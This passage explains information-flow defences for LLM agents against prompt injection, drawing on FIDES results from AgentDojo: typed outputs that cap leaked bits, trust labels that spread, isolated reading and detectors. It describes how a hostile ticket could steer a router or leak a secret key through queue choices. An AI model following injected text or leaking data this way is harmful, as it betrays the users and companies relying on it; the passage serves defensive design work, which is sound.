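A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, and a three-level priority rating about 1.6 bits. Costa and colleagues include this kind of limit in FIDES by recording an output's type in its label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text while rejecting a free-form sentence from the same source.

The limit is useful against data theft. Suppose a router's context mistakenly contains a 128-bit secret key, and an attacker can see which queue each ticket enters. Stealing the whole key would take at least

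128 / 2.32 ≈ 55.2

tickets, which means 56 in practice. A single free-form reply could reveal it at once. Keeping the key out of the context is better still, but the small output gives the company time to notice a mistake.

The router can exceed the limit if it also writes a note explaining its decision, because the note can contain far more than 2.3 bits. It can also exceed the limit if it reads ten tickets in one run, because a hostile ticket could influence all ten decisions, for a total of about 23 bits. The company can avoid both problems by running the model separately on each ticket and discarding any output that isn't the name of a queue.

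The number of bits in an output is a poor measure of the harm it can do. The router can still send a ticket to the wrong queue, and the one-bit answer to "Approve the refund?" might be worth thousands of dollars. A company could therefore let the router choose freely among queues whose staff read each ticket before acting, and require approval only when it picks a queue that pays refunds automatically.

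### When labels spread

The main practical objection to the lowest-trust rule is that low-trust labels spread through a company until nearly every action needs approval. A reply quotes an outsider, a summary includes the reply, and a report draws on the summary. Each step applies the rule reasonably, but constant approval requests can lead to what Costa and colleagues call "confirmation fatigue".

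Their results support the objection. With policy checks, the basic planner's completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Once it had read one untrusted message, it could no longer take most of the actions the task required.

Isolated reading, which keeps untrusted text out of the planner's conversation, is the best-tested response. FIDES used it to raise the task completion rate with policy checks on from 20.0% to 47.6% for Slack tasks and from 37.0% to 59.0% for office tasks. It did worse than the basic planner on travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the hidden variables badly and the policies already allowed many actions after the planner had read untrusted text. Isolated reading helps most when the user has already decided what to do and only the content comes from outside, such as when Alice asks for a summary to be sent to Charlie.

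Typed outputs help when the assistant has to decide something from the text. The yes-or-no answer about a meeting lets the planner continue without reading the email. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their AgentDojo tests because they considered it unnecessary for most of the tasks, so only the design supports its claimed benefit. The lack of a test is unfortunate because typed outputs are probably the most important remedy for routers.

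An application can limit the spread of labels by labelling each field of a record separately, so that a payment's date stays trusted even if a stranger wrote its description. Another method, which Costa and colleagues describe but did not use, finds the messages that mattered to an answer and has the model write the answer again from those alone. If Bob's email didn't matter, the new answer does not carry his label. Bob's text could still have affected which messages were chosen, so a cautious company would not rely on this method for payments.

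A company could also raise a document's trust level after a prompt injection detector has cleared it. This would greatly reduce the number of approvals, but any attack the detector missed would be labeled trusted. Costa and colleagues allow for this approach but warn that relying too much on detectors would weaken the guarantee.

The spread of low-trust labels matters more when an assistant must often choose its actions from what an outsider wrote. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks this way, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. If real work is similar, an email assistant that mostly searches and summarises could operate under these rules with few interruptions, because a low-trust label has no effect until an action depends on it. A service desk is harder to run this way because nearly every decision depends on a customer's words.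 The company has to choose which decisions are small enough to leave to the model and pay people to review the others.
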